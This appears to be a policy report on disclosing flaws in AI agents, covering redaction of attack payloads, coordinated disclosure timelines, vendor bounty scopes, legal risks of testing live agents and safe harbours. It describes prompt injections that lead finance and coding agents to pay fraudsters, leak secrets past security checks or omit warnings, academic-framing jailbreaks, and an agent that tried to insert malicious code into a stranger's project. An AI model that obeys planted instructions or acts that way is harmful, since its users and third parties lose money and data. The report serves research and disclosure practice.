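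The value of redaction therefore depends on the attacker. Redaction stops someone who would only paste a ready-made note into an invoice. It delays someone who can describe the weakness to a chatbot and try a few versions. It does little against a group with a copy of the agent and an automated attack program. Authors who redact should say which of these attackers they expect to stop, because readers can't tell from "we withheld the payloads."

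### What does redaction cost other researchers?

Suppose a second team wants to repeat the invoice study but can't obtain the note. It writes its own from the paper's description and measures a success rate of 9% instead of 24%. The original result may have been wrong, the new note may be weaker, or the model may have changed. Without the original note, the team can't easily tell which.

The same problem affects defences. A company that claims to have stopped the attack needs to test its fix against the version that worked. Customers need that version too, because if only the company has the note, no one else can check whether the fix works.

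Peer review can fill part of the gap. *The Trojan Example* gave reviewers the full jailbreak material, including harmful outputs, so they could check the reported success rates by hand. The public version was to keep the templates and testing code but leave out the harmful material. This is better than asking reviewers to trust a percentage, but they have limited time and usually see a paper only once, so they can't check whether the attack still works on a model released a year later. Schwarz's restricted archive has a similar limitation, because a researcher who is neither a reviewer nor an affected provider has no automatic access to it.

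Access on request solves this only if someone answers the requests. A single author may change jobs or lose the files, and has no obvious way to tell a doctoral student from a fraudster with a university email address. A conference or public institute could hold the material and apply the same rules to everyone. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found that release practices vary widely and called for a more uniform norm, though it didn't recommend one.

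Others can repeat much of a sandboxed study without its best payload. The invoice researchers could publish the invented invoices, the code that checks the ledger, and the number of successes for each model. They could include a deliberately weak note, so that others can confirm that the sandbox works and test whether a defence reduces the success rate. They could give the effective note to the model's developer and to a few outside teams that agree to repeat the main result. They could also publish that note's fingerprint in the paper, so that anyone who receives the note later can check that it is the one that worked 48 times.

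This arrangement would still give a capable attacker something to practise on. Before publishing, the researchers can test whether an automated program can turn the weak note into an effective one within an hour. If it can, withholding the effective note achieves little, and the main decision is whether to release the sandbox.

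## Who is told about a flaw in an agent, and when?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it, works best when one company makes the product and can repair it. In a sandboxed study, deciding whom to tell is the hard part. The researchers may have built the agent themselves, and those who could prevent the harm may include the model's developer, a software company and thousands of firms that run something similar. Researchers can write to the developer and the software company, but most of those firms will learn of the flaw only from the published paper.

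### The usual steps

The disclosure process has six steps. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain set out the vendor's side in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

1. Confirm the flaw. The researchers repeat the attack, and stop once they have shown that it works.
2. Find the responsible party. CISA recommends that companies post a contact on their website in a file called security.txt.
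3. Report it. The researchers send a summary and, ideally, a minimal demonstration and an assessment of the impact. The vendor should reply within a set time, such as two or three business days.
4. Agree on a date. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret, which security researchers call an embargo.
5. Fix it. The vendor repairs the flaw, lets the researchers check the repair, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in its products.
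6. Publish. The vendor tells customers what to install or change, and gives the flaw a CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The researchers publish their own account.

CISA warns vendors against silent fixes, where a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because far fewer customers then install the repair. It also warns that a long embargo doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. An attacker may find the flaw independently, and each extra person who knows about it makes a leak more likely.

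The time between reporting a flaw and publishing it varies widely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of CUJO AI, a security company, gives vendors 90 days. The open-source community's security mailing lists accept embargoes of at most 14 days, as Dahlman (2026) points out in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to one of those lists.

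CERT/CC shortens its default period of 45 days if attackers are already using the flaw, and extends it if a fix would require changing a standard or the core of an operating system. It sees no benefit in a shorter default because it considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation. It also refuses to wait indefinitely for a fix. In its experience, researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to release everything to force the vendor to act.

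CERT/CC is a coordinator, an organisation that acts as an intermediary between researchers and vendors. It passes on the report, negotiates the publication date, and gives early notice to others who can help, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. It can also assign the CVE number if no vendor is able to, or if several vendors can't agree on who should. Researchers might need a coordinator when a vendor doesn't reply. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, asks for a reply within 7 days, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets it turn to a coordinator after at least three attempts to reach the vendor over 30 days or more. But CERT/CC can decline a case, which leaves the researchers to deal with the vendor themselves.

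Companies that sell products in the EU also have legal reporting deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report with a 14-day deadline, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. These duties apply to flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and to severe incidents, so a finding from a sandbox wouldn't normally trigger them.

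A deadline helps only if the vendor uses the time. Cline had known about the flaw in its coding tool for 39 days when Khan announced it, so CERT/CC's default 45-day deadline would have given the company just six more.

### Why a sandbox finding fits badly

The first difficulty is confirming the flaw. With ordinary software, researchers can often show that a certain input produces the wrong result every time. The invoice researchers can show only that their note led to a payment in 48 of 200 runs. If the model's developer tried the note five times, it would have about a one in four chance of seeing no payment (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25) and might conclude that the report was wrong. The report therefore needs to include the number of runs, the settings, the model's version and the date, since a company can change a hosted model without its customers noticing.

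Finding the responsible party is harder still. Wang and Saxena wrote their trading agent themselves, in 130 lines of code, and no company maintains it, so in a narrow sense they had nobody to tell. But its decisions came from an OpenAI model, and other people connect models to news feeds in much the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes prompt injection as a grey area with no established disclosure framework, because the weakness comes from how a model behaves rather than from a mistake in its code.

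Researchers can often locate a weakness by changing one part of the sandbox at a time. The invoice researchers, for example, could swap in a model from another developer. If the payments stop, the first model is a likely cause, and the researchers should tell its developer. If the payments continue with every model tested, the weakness probably lies in a design that lets one model both read suppliers' documents and choose whom to pay, so the researchers should tell several developers. They could then add the rule that blocks payments to unlisted accounts, to see whether a firm can prevent the loss whatever its model does.

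Asking who can stop the harm is therefore more useful than asking whose fault it is, and often more than one party can stop it.

| Where the weakness lies | Finance or law case | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An accounts agent obeys a planted note | The model's developer | Train the model to resist such notes, though some will still work |
| Agent software | An agent makes a payment before it has reasoned about the request | The maker of the software | Run one action at a time and check each |
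| Finished product | Vincent AI displayed hidden code from a document as a login screen | vLex | Show answers as plain text |
| Tool or add-on | Several add-ons together remove a cash crisis from an investment memo | The marketplace operator, the maker of the agent software and the deployer | Check add-ons together; install fewer of them |
| Deployer's settings | A law agent copies a client's file to a folder that other staff can open | The law firm | Limit which folders the agent can write to |
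| Outside information | A trading agent sells on false news | The investor or the trading platform | Require a second source; cap the size of each trade |

The disclosure process fits the trading case worst. The model followed its instructions for handling the news it received, so its developer has no obvious bug to fix. A platform that offers the agent to customers could limit trades, but a researcher who wrote only to OpenAI would not have reached the people best able to act.

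A vendor may also decide that there is no flaw. The Hacker News covers two reports about Google's products. Miggo Security found that a malicious calendar invitation could make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into an event that the attacker could often see, and its private report led to a fix. XM Cyber found that someone with minimal permissions could take over a more powerful account in Google's platform for building agents, but Google replied that the services were "working as intended". When a vendor takes this position, only deployers can reduce the risk, and they learn about it through publication. In this case, they can reduce it by reviewing who has those permissions.

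### Firms that nobody tested

Suppose the invoice researchers report the flaw to the model's developer, which promises to improve the next version. A furniture maker runs a similar accounts agent on the same model, but the researchers don't know the company exists.

The researchers can't write to every such firm, but they owe each one enough information to recognise the design and protect itself. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* points out that knowledge of a vulnerability can help attackers if deployers have no way to reduce their own risk. The researchers could publish a description that the furniture maker can check against its own agent in an afternoon: the agent reads documents from suppliers, it chooses the account to pay, and nothing outside the model checks its choice. A firm whose agent fits this whole description should assume it is exposed and add the payment rule.

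Vendors such as vLex know who their customers are and can contact them directly. The developers of an open-source trading agent may not know who downloaded it, so a warning on the project's page may be the best they can do.

Early warnings are difficult to share fairly. CERT/CC may tell critical infrastructure sites about a flaw before the public if it thinks they are at risk, and a large bank might qualify. A small furniture maker would find out with the public, including fraudsters. But warning every small firm early would amount to publishing the flaw, so the fairest solution is probably to keep the time between the first warnings and publication short.

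If a weakness affects several known products, researchers can write to each maker. The security company Wiz did this with GhostApproval, a flaw in six AI coding assistants. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*, Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it critical or high-severity and fixed it, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The same weakness may also exist in products that nobody has tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* covers an attack on the two companies' coding agents. The researchers who found it expected it to work on other companies' agents, because those products also let the agent decide which code is safe to run. That is a reasonable basis for warning the other companies, but whoever warns them should make clear that nobody has tried the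 attack on their products. Otherwise, a small company could spend a week looking for a flaw it doesn't have.

### What happened after real reports

PromptArmor's report on Vincent AI is the most straightforward case. PromptArmor told vLex about the fake login screen and a few related weaknesses in how the product displayed text, and recommended changes. vLex made the changes before PromptArmor published, and PromptArmor praised vLex's speed. But the report gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long vLex's customers were exposed.

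The process worked because PromptArmor tested a finished product, one company controlled it, and the most dangerous part was an ordinary software mistake. Few sandboxed studies have all these advantages. PromptArmor also published the hidden text in its article, with the attacker's web address removed. After the fix, this posed little risk to vLex's customers, but it posed more to users of any other legal assistant that displayed its answers in the same unsafe way, because vLex's fix did not protect them.

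Novee Security reported a design weakness in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, attacked the agents in the companies' own code repositories. He kept each company's default settings, so none of them could blame a customer's configuration, as Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

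Meged found three weaknesses in Anthropic's agent, the second and third after the company had repaired the previous one. The first let him run a program of his choice despite 23 security checks. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line, and Meged extracted secrets through commands that the agent could still run without approval. Finally, he got the secrets out through public download counters on another website, so the agent never had to contact a server he controlled.

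In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says each of Anthropic's fixes closed the specific hole he had reported, and that the fixes were not lazy or inadequate. But each one showed him what the company now counted as safe, and so where to look next. An attacker who compared two versions of the software might learn the same thing, so fixing a flaw silently may not keep it secret from the people most likely to exploit it.

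At all three companies, the underlying problem was that one part of the software marked something as safe, and a later part with more power relied on that label without checking again. In response, Google changed what its agent trusts when it runs unattended, even though the change could break customers' existing set-ups. OpenAI split its agent's work into isolated jobs. Novee made the flaws public in late July 2026, and all three companies had patched them by the time Witts wrote about Meged's conference talk in August.

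The published accounts describe repeated patching only for Anthropic. Meged may have gone back to Anthropic's agent more often, so this doesn't show that the other companies' repairs were better. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* adds that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned a CVE number. A customer who relied on the CVE catalogue for warnings would have learned about the flaw late.

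Novee's experience also raises the question of what a deadline should apply to. If each bug has its own deadline, a vendor can meet them all without changing the design that produced the bugs. Researchers who notice a pattern could report it as a separate finding with its own deadline. Meged's advice to deployers already addresses such patterns, and a firm can follow it without knowing about any particular bug. He tells them to trace everything the agent produces to the next stage that uses it, and to check whether that stage has more power than the original approval allowed for. For an accounts agent, this would mean checking whether the agent can edit a supplier record that is later used to determine which accounts it may pay.

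Some researchers have reported flaws to a marketplace instead of a product's maker. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took real skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and spread an attack across several of them so that each change looked harmless. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. In one finance case, the agent had to summarise the earnings call of a company with 11 weeks of cash left. The first skill filed the warnings under regulatory disclosures, the second gave those disclosures little weight, and the third left low-weight material out of the memo. The agent's memo recommended "Buy/Hold" and didn't mention the cash crisis.

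Zhu and colleagues write that they gave affected marketplace operators a "remediation window", but they don't give its length in their ethics statement. It is unclear what an operator could have fixed in that time. The altered skills were the researchers' own copies, so there was nothing to remove from the marketplace. An operator could improve its screening, but existing scanners passed more than 86% of the altered skills when checking them individually and more than 80% of the sets when checking them together. The researchers' own scanner, which looks for harmful combinations, cut the share of undetected attacks by over 30 percentage points for chains like the one in the finance case, but by less for other patterns.

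An operator that wanted to act would therefore have had to research a fix rather than install an existing patch. The ethics statement mentions only marketplace operators, but the makers of the agent software could also help, because their design lets every skill read what the others have written. A deployer could act sooner than either group by having a person compare the memo with the original transcript.

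### Does a known attack need reporting?

Harry Owiredu-Ashley, who carried out the *ADVERSA* study of jailbreaks, did not notify any vendor. He had attacked three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, through their live interfaces. Four of his 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first attempt. The successful prompts presented a harmful request as academic research, a network test or security training. He argued that he had found no new technical vulnerability because earlier papers had described this kind of framing.

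If a technique is already public, an embargo can't keep it secret. That is a good reason to publish without one, but a weaker reason for not telling the vendors at all. Anthropic surely knew that academic framing could fool a model, but it may not have known that one such prompt got full compliance from Opus 4.6 in the first round. If a well-known attack still works on a current model, either the developer's defences have failed or the developer never built any.

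The case for reporting has limits. Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each combination of model and request, so he couldn't estimate how often the prompts worked. Each vendor would have learned about one or two successes of a familiar kind, and its security staff might have had more urgent reports to read. But emailing the prompts to the vendors would have taken him little effort, and he could have published the same day.

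The argument is also too broad, because researchers have been publishing prompt injections for years and almost any team that attacks an agent could say that its class of attack is already known. Meged could have said so too, since he used prompt injection to deliver his attacks. But the flaws he found were in how each product determined what to trust, and the companies needed his reports to fix them, because the effect of a known class of attack on a particular product may still be unknown.

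A team that attacks an agent built on a commercial model in a simulated office should tell the model's developer what worked, even if it has no reason to delay publication. Whether the type of attack is already known determines only how long the team should wait before publishing.

### One form for many recipients

If a planted note works on models from four developers, the researchers may have to fill in four forms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a single form in *FLARE-AI*, an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI. They first compared 12 existing schemes, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

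The schemes had 7 to 53 fields. Most recorded the model's name but not the details that developers need, such as its version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

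Reporters using FLARE-AI first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the material can be illegal. The other two answers determine the type of report. The invoice researchers would answer that nobody has lost money but a fraudster could use the flaw, so they would file a vulnerability report.

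A short report has six required fields, for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its effects and the time. A full report has up to 30 fields, including optional ones for steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, supporting files and plans for publication. The statistical evidence is essential for a sandboxed study, because a developer who knows that the flaw appeared in 24% of 200 runs can judge how many times to try the note before giving up.

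The reporter can download the finished report and send it privately, or choose from dozens of recipients, including AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. If the reporter names a model, the system adds its developer to the suggested recipients. If a flaw affects many systems, the report can start CERT/CC's process for cases involving several vendors. The system doesn't store reports centrally by default, and it is designed to give developers the full technical details but incident databases only public information. The reports are machine-readable, so each recipient can convert them to its own format.

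This would save researchers a lot of work. But FLARE-AI can deliver a report only to the developer of the model, not to the furniture maker that runs an agent on it. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread from one company's model into other companies' products, and most finance and law agents are built on another company's model. Sending a report to more people also makes a leak more likely, so people who report flaws still have to decide who needs the payload and who needs only a warning.

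There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers have tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues consulted mostly North American and European organisations. They don't present FLARE-AI as a way to meet legal reporting duties.

### What does a deadline mean without a complete fix?

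For ordinary software, a disclosure deadline limits how long the public waits for a patch. There may never be a patch that stops a model from obeying planted notes, but CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would still pass. CERT/CC accepts the difficulty of changing an operating system as a reason for an extension, and a developer could argue that retraining a model is just as hard. But an extension is useful only if the developer says what it will do with the extra time.

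A deadline can apply to a partial measure instead of a complete fix. CISA accepts changed settings and added controls as remedies, as well as software repairs. Within 45 days, the developer in the invoice case could test the note on its current models, warn customers whose agents make payments, and recommend the rule that blocks unlisted accounts. These steps would not make the model immune, but they would give customers a way to avoid most of the losses.

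Some open-source maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worthwhile. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. In a reply, also titled *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that other maintainers facing a flood of reports, including the Linux kernel maintainers, seemed to agree.

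Their argument is strongest for open-source code, which anyone can have a model search for flaws. It also applies to the general finding that an accounts agent may obey a supplier's note, since a fraudster could think of that without help. It applies less well to a note that the researchers tuned over hundreds of runs. This is a reason to set two dates, an early one for disclosing the weakness and the payment rule, and a later one for deciding what to do with the note.

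On the later date, perhaps six months after the report, the researchers could test the note again on the developer's current models. If it no longer works on these or on other models that firms still use, they can release it with little risk and let others check the original result. If it still works, they can publish only the new success rate, which puts pressure on the developer without giving fraudsters the text.

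The early date should be soon, because the joinery firm and the furniture maker can't add the payment rule until they know they need it. But the developer needs time to check the report and prepare a warning for its customers, which may take a few weeks. If the developer says it plans to do nothing before the agreed date, waiting protects nobody, and the researchers should publish the finding right away, without the note.

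## What do vendors and the law offer researchers who report flaws?

Most AI vendors accept reports of ordinary security flaws, but few say whether they want to hear that their agent follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The law offers researchers little protection. Anyone who tests a live agent without permission may break computer-misuse law and the vendor's terms, even with good intentions, and a vendor's promise not to sue removes only part of the legal risk. Testing in a sandbox avoids most of that risk, so researchers may choose one for legal as well as ethical reasons.

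### Which flaws vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, taken from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. For each company, the researchers looked for a security.txt file, checked the main bug bounty platforms (where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws) and searched the web. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies (36%). About 40% offered rewards, and 16% had a policy for accepting reports but didn't pay.

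Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws most relevant to agents.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
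| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The same attack can fit several rows, so how researchers describe it matters. The invoice researchers could report that a model follows instructions in documents, but a vendor may call that expected behaviour. They could instead report that a supplier can make an agent send money without authorisation, which is a kind of flaw that no policy in the study excluded.

Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because they had no demonstrable impact, and five did so because nobody could reproduce them consistently. Both reasons could count against a sandboxed study, because its only victim is fictional and its attack may work in just a quarter of runs.

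Piao and colleagues put 46 vendors in a "proactive" group that tells researchers how to report AI flaws. Another 115 accept reports but don't mention AI, and the remaining 103 either have no channel or refuse AI reports. (The counts are slightly inconsistent, because the 46 and the seven that refuse add up to more than 48.) A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

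There is much less evidence on finance and law. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, was one of the seven that refused AI reports, though it described applications built on language models as only "temporarily out of scope". Piao and colleagues' preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI suggests they haven't started to address AI flaws in their policies. Many makers of accounting and contract-review agents are probably vendors of this kind. They could at least tell researchers which company's model they use, as Piao and colleagues recommend, so that a report about the model can reach its developer.

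### What the largest developers say now

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty in March for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers third-party prompt injection against OpenAI's own agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, if the attack makes the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The public bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers only in occasional private programmes.

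The note in the invoice study would fail this test, because it led to a payment in only 24% of runs, or 30% of those in which the agent opened it. A fraudster who sent the note to three similar firms would have a 56% chance of getting at least one payment if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56). The threshold saves OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't repeat, but it's a poor measure of how much a flaw could cost.

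The invoice researchers would have a second problem because they built the agent themselves. Wang and Saxena also built theirs, though their false news worked often enough to meet the 50% threshold. OpenAI may accept flaws outside its list if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, so accepting a report on either study would be at its discretion.

Anthropic has separate programmes for security flaws and jailbreaks. In May 2026, it was directing security reports to a public bounty on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for companies (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the request, on systems with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3.

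Google rewards reports of "rogue actions", such as a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door or sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Piao and colleagues found that Google told researchers a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That reasoning works for a chatbot but not for an indirect injection, where the victim is someone other than the attacker. Google evidently recognises this, since it rewards reports of planted instructions.

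By August 2025, Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to adjust how it assessed and paid for reports. It also had a separate severity scale for AI flaws.

Even a developer with several channels for reporting flaws may not reply. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Thomas Rivasseau describes reporting the same jailbreak technique to three developers in spring 2026. OpenAI had a form for such reports and replied within days. Google didn't respond to two reports he sent through Gemini's built-in reporting function. He got no useful reply from Anthropic's user-safety address, so he had to take its researchers' email addresses from their papers.

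Rivasseau wrote that he found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. The company's jailbreak bounty may have been the right place, but it covers only universal jailbreaks of certain systems, so it may have excluded his attack.

### The legal risk of testing a live agent

A test may be illegal even if the vendor is willing to read the resulting report. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and allows private lawsuits as well as prosecution. The UK Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for research in the public interest. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, argue that both laws fail to distinguish malicious hacking from good-faith research.

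Suppose the invoice researchers emailed their note to a real joinery firm without its permission. They wouldn't log in to anything, and firms expect suppliers to send them invoices. But the note is meant to make the firm's agent use its access to the bank account for the sender's benefit. A prosecutor could call this unauthorised access through the agent. A defence lawyer could reply that the firm gave the agent its access and the researchers only sent text. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

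If the agent paid, the researchers' legal problem would be simpler, because they would have obtained money with a fake invoice. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) examines how fraud law affects research that relies on deception, as planting a note does. The paper considers the older risks, from the CFAA, copyright law and terms of service, to be better understood than they were and in some respects much reduced.

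One reason for the improvement is that the US Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren* (2021). In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, warns that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a law agent that gives one-sided advice may have a serious fault that nobody would call a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. In Britain, the government committed in late 2025 to revising the Computer Misuse Act, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post by disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection.

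Researchers who test only in a sandbox still face contractual risks. The invoice researchers own their simulated bank, but they use the model under its provider's terms. The provider can close their account before they finish if it mistakes their 200 runs for fraud or if its rules prohibit such prompts. Publication can also create legal problems. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) includes a section on publishing code that others may misuse. Even a team that never touched a live system should therefore get legal advice before it releases its attack generator.

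### How legal risk changes research

Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had experienced legal risk. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight people, including lawyers, who together had supported thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours and ended in January 2026.

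*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that security researchers named contract law as a source of risk more often than any anti-hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) came second. Essential work often risked breaching the terms of the system under study, and some of those terms restricted independent testing or the reporting of results. Even a legally weak threat could take a great deal of time and money to deal with.

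Some responded by abandoning projects or keeping their results to themselves. One withdrew a conference talk. Others collected vulnerabilities they were afraid to disclose, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. The vendor then can't fix the flaws, and the researcher becomes a target for anyone who wants them. In *Above the Parapets*, three researchers said people had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence.

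Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly very satisfied, and sometimes a vendor dropped its threat as soon as a lawyer appeared. Experiences with university lawyers were more often bad than good, and one participant pointed out that these lawyers work for the university.

Park and Thomas's study shows how legal risk can affect a project, but not how many researchers have faced it, because they looked for people who had. Participants recommended precautions such as using public data, collecting as little data as possible and avoiding contracts where they could. Researchers who test in a sandbox full of synthetic data take most of these precautions at once, since they own the systems and use no client's records.

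It is therefore reasonable to suspect that some teams use sandboxes partly because they or their universities fear a lawsuit, though the evidence is indirect. The usual ethics statement gives no legal reasons, and a team could easily have both legal and ethical ones. Researchers do nothing wrong by obeying the law, and asking a bank's permission before attacking its agent protects the bank's customers as well as the researchers. But if a team had no lawful way to test a live agent, readers can learn little about its ethical judgement from its statement that it attacked no live target.

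Legal caution also tends to focus on the experiment. Like an ethics board, a lawyer reviewing the invoice study might approve it without considering the firms that a published note could harm. *Above the Parapets* reports that Park and Thomas want conferences to separate law from ethics in their policies. For sandboxed studies, that separation would make it harder to present a legal precaution as an ethical argument for publication.

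The drawback of preferring sandboxes is that independent researchers leave many real products untested. Supervised tests of banks cover a few of them, but a firm that sells contract-review software to small practices may never undergo one. Terms of use that prohibit attacks won't stop criminals from attacking its product.

### Two tests without permission

Some researchers test live products anyway. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes a March 2026 attack by the security company Rein Security on a large retailer's AI shopping assistant. Rein's researchers used only the public mobile app. They started with an indirect prompt injection through a feature that reads outside websites to compare products, and they say they were eventually able to run code in the system behind the agent.

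Rein says it changed no production systems and saw no user data beyond its own test session. It reported the flaws the day after finding them and published its account 125 days later, on 16 July. It says the retailer had fixed nothing by then. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

This was the worst outcome for the retailer's customers. They couldn't avoid the assistant because they didn't know which one it was, while anyone who recognised it from the description could look for the flaws. Outsiders also can't check Rein's claims, including its claim that it kept within limits. That matters because running code on a retailer's live system is a serious step even if the code does nothing harmful.

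The other case went much better. In October 2025, a researcher examining the legal software company Filevine found a web address that gave out a powerful access key without asking for a login. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool*, the researcher's own account, reports that the key opened a law firm's file store. A search there for "confidential" returned nearly 100,000 results, slightly fewer than the "100k+ Confidential Files" in the account's full title. The researcher then stopped and contacted Filevine the same day.

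Filevine replied to the researcher's report after eight days and confirmed a fix on 21 November. The researcher published *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) on 3 December, 37 days after the report, with the company's permission. The researcher concluded from conversations with Filevine that the problem affected only one law firm, on a system that wasn't in production use.

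This was an ordinary access flaw, and the researcher never had to deceive a model. The live test found a mistake that a sandboxed study of a law agent would almost certainly have missed, because researchers who build their own file store don't reproduce a vendor's mistakes.

The researcher took a legal risk by searching a law firm's files with a key that nobody had meant to give them. A hostile company could have called that unauthorised access, but Filevine thanked the researcher. The files contained other people's confidential information, though, and neither the law firm nor its clients had agreed to the search. The publication also troubled an uninvolved law firm with a similar name, which asked the researcher to confirm that the files weren't its own.

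Both testers say that they limited what they did. The main difference was the vendor's response, which a researcher can't know before starting.

### A safe harbour for AI research

A safe harbour is a promise to protect researchers who follow certain rules. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues launched an open letter asking AI companies to make such a promise. The accompanying paper, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, proposes a legal safe harbour, so that companies don't sue researchers for good-faith safety work, and a technical one, so that companies don't suspend researchers' accounts for it.

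Companies already invite selected outsiders to test their models. OpenAI, for example, has a network of vetted testers, but it commissions the work and chooses who does it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that such programmes can't replace independent access, because they represent too few communities, have too little funding and depend on the companies' incentives. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for third-party researchers.

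The closest thing to an industry-wide commitment is a standard text that HackerOne (2026) introduced in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive some of their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers who face claims from others.

It is hard to tell how many programmes have adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research. An informal count by the toolmaker pwnkit, *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), found the older safe harbour, for conventional security research, on 171 of 590 programmes (29%). The count doesn't cover the AI version, and its raw data isn't public. In the vendor study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

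HackerOne's AI version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. An accounts agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a bank's payment service. If only the software company adopts the text, a researcher whose test reaches the bank has no promise from the bank. If the bank brought a claim, the software company would have to support the researcher but couldn't block the claim.

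The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect careless testing. Good faith depends on what testers intend, and careless people usually mean well. AISI did not intend to harm anyone when it gave agents internet access for a hacking exercise, but one agent still tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's project. A well-meaning student who attacks a live law agent could expose a client's file and then cite the vendor's promise as a defence.

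Existing policies partly address this by setting conditions. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw, avoid taking or deleting data, and coordinate the timing of publication. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* tells researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they try it. If the two sides disagree about whether the work was in good faith, it refers them to common best practice. Testers of agents have very little such practice to draw on, unlike conventional security testers, who have decades of it. A safe harbour also binds only the companies that offer it, so a client whose file leaked could still sue the student.

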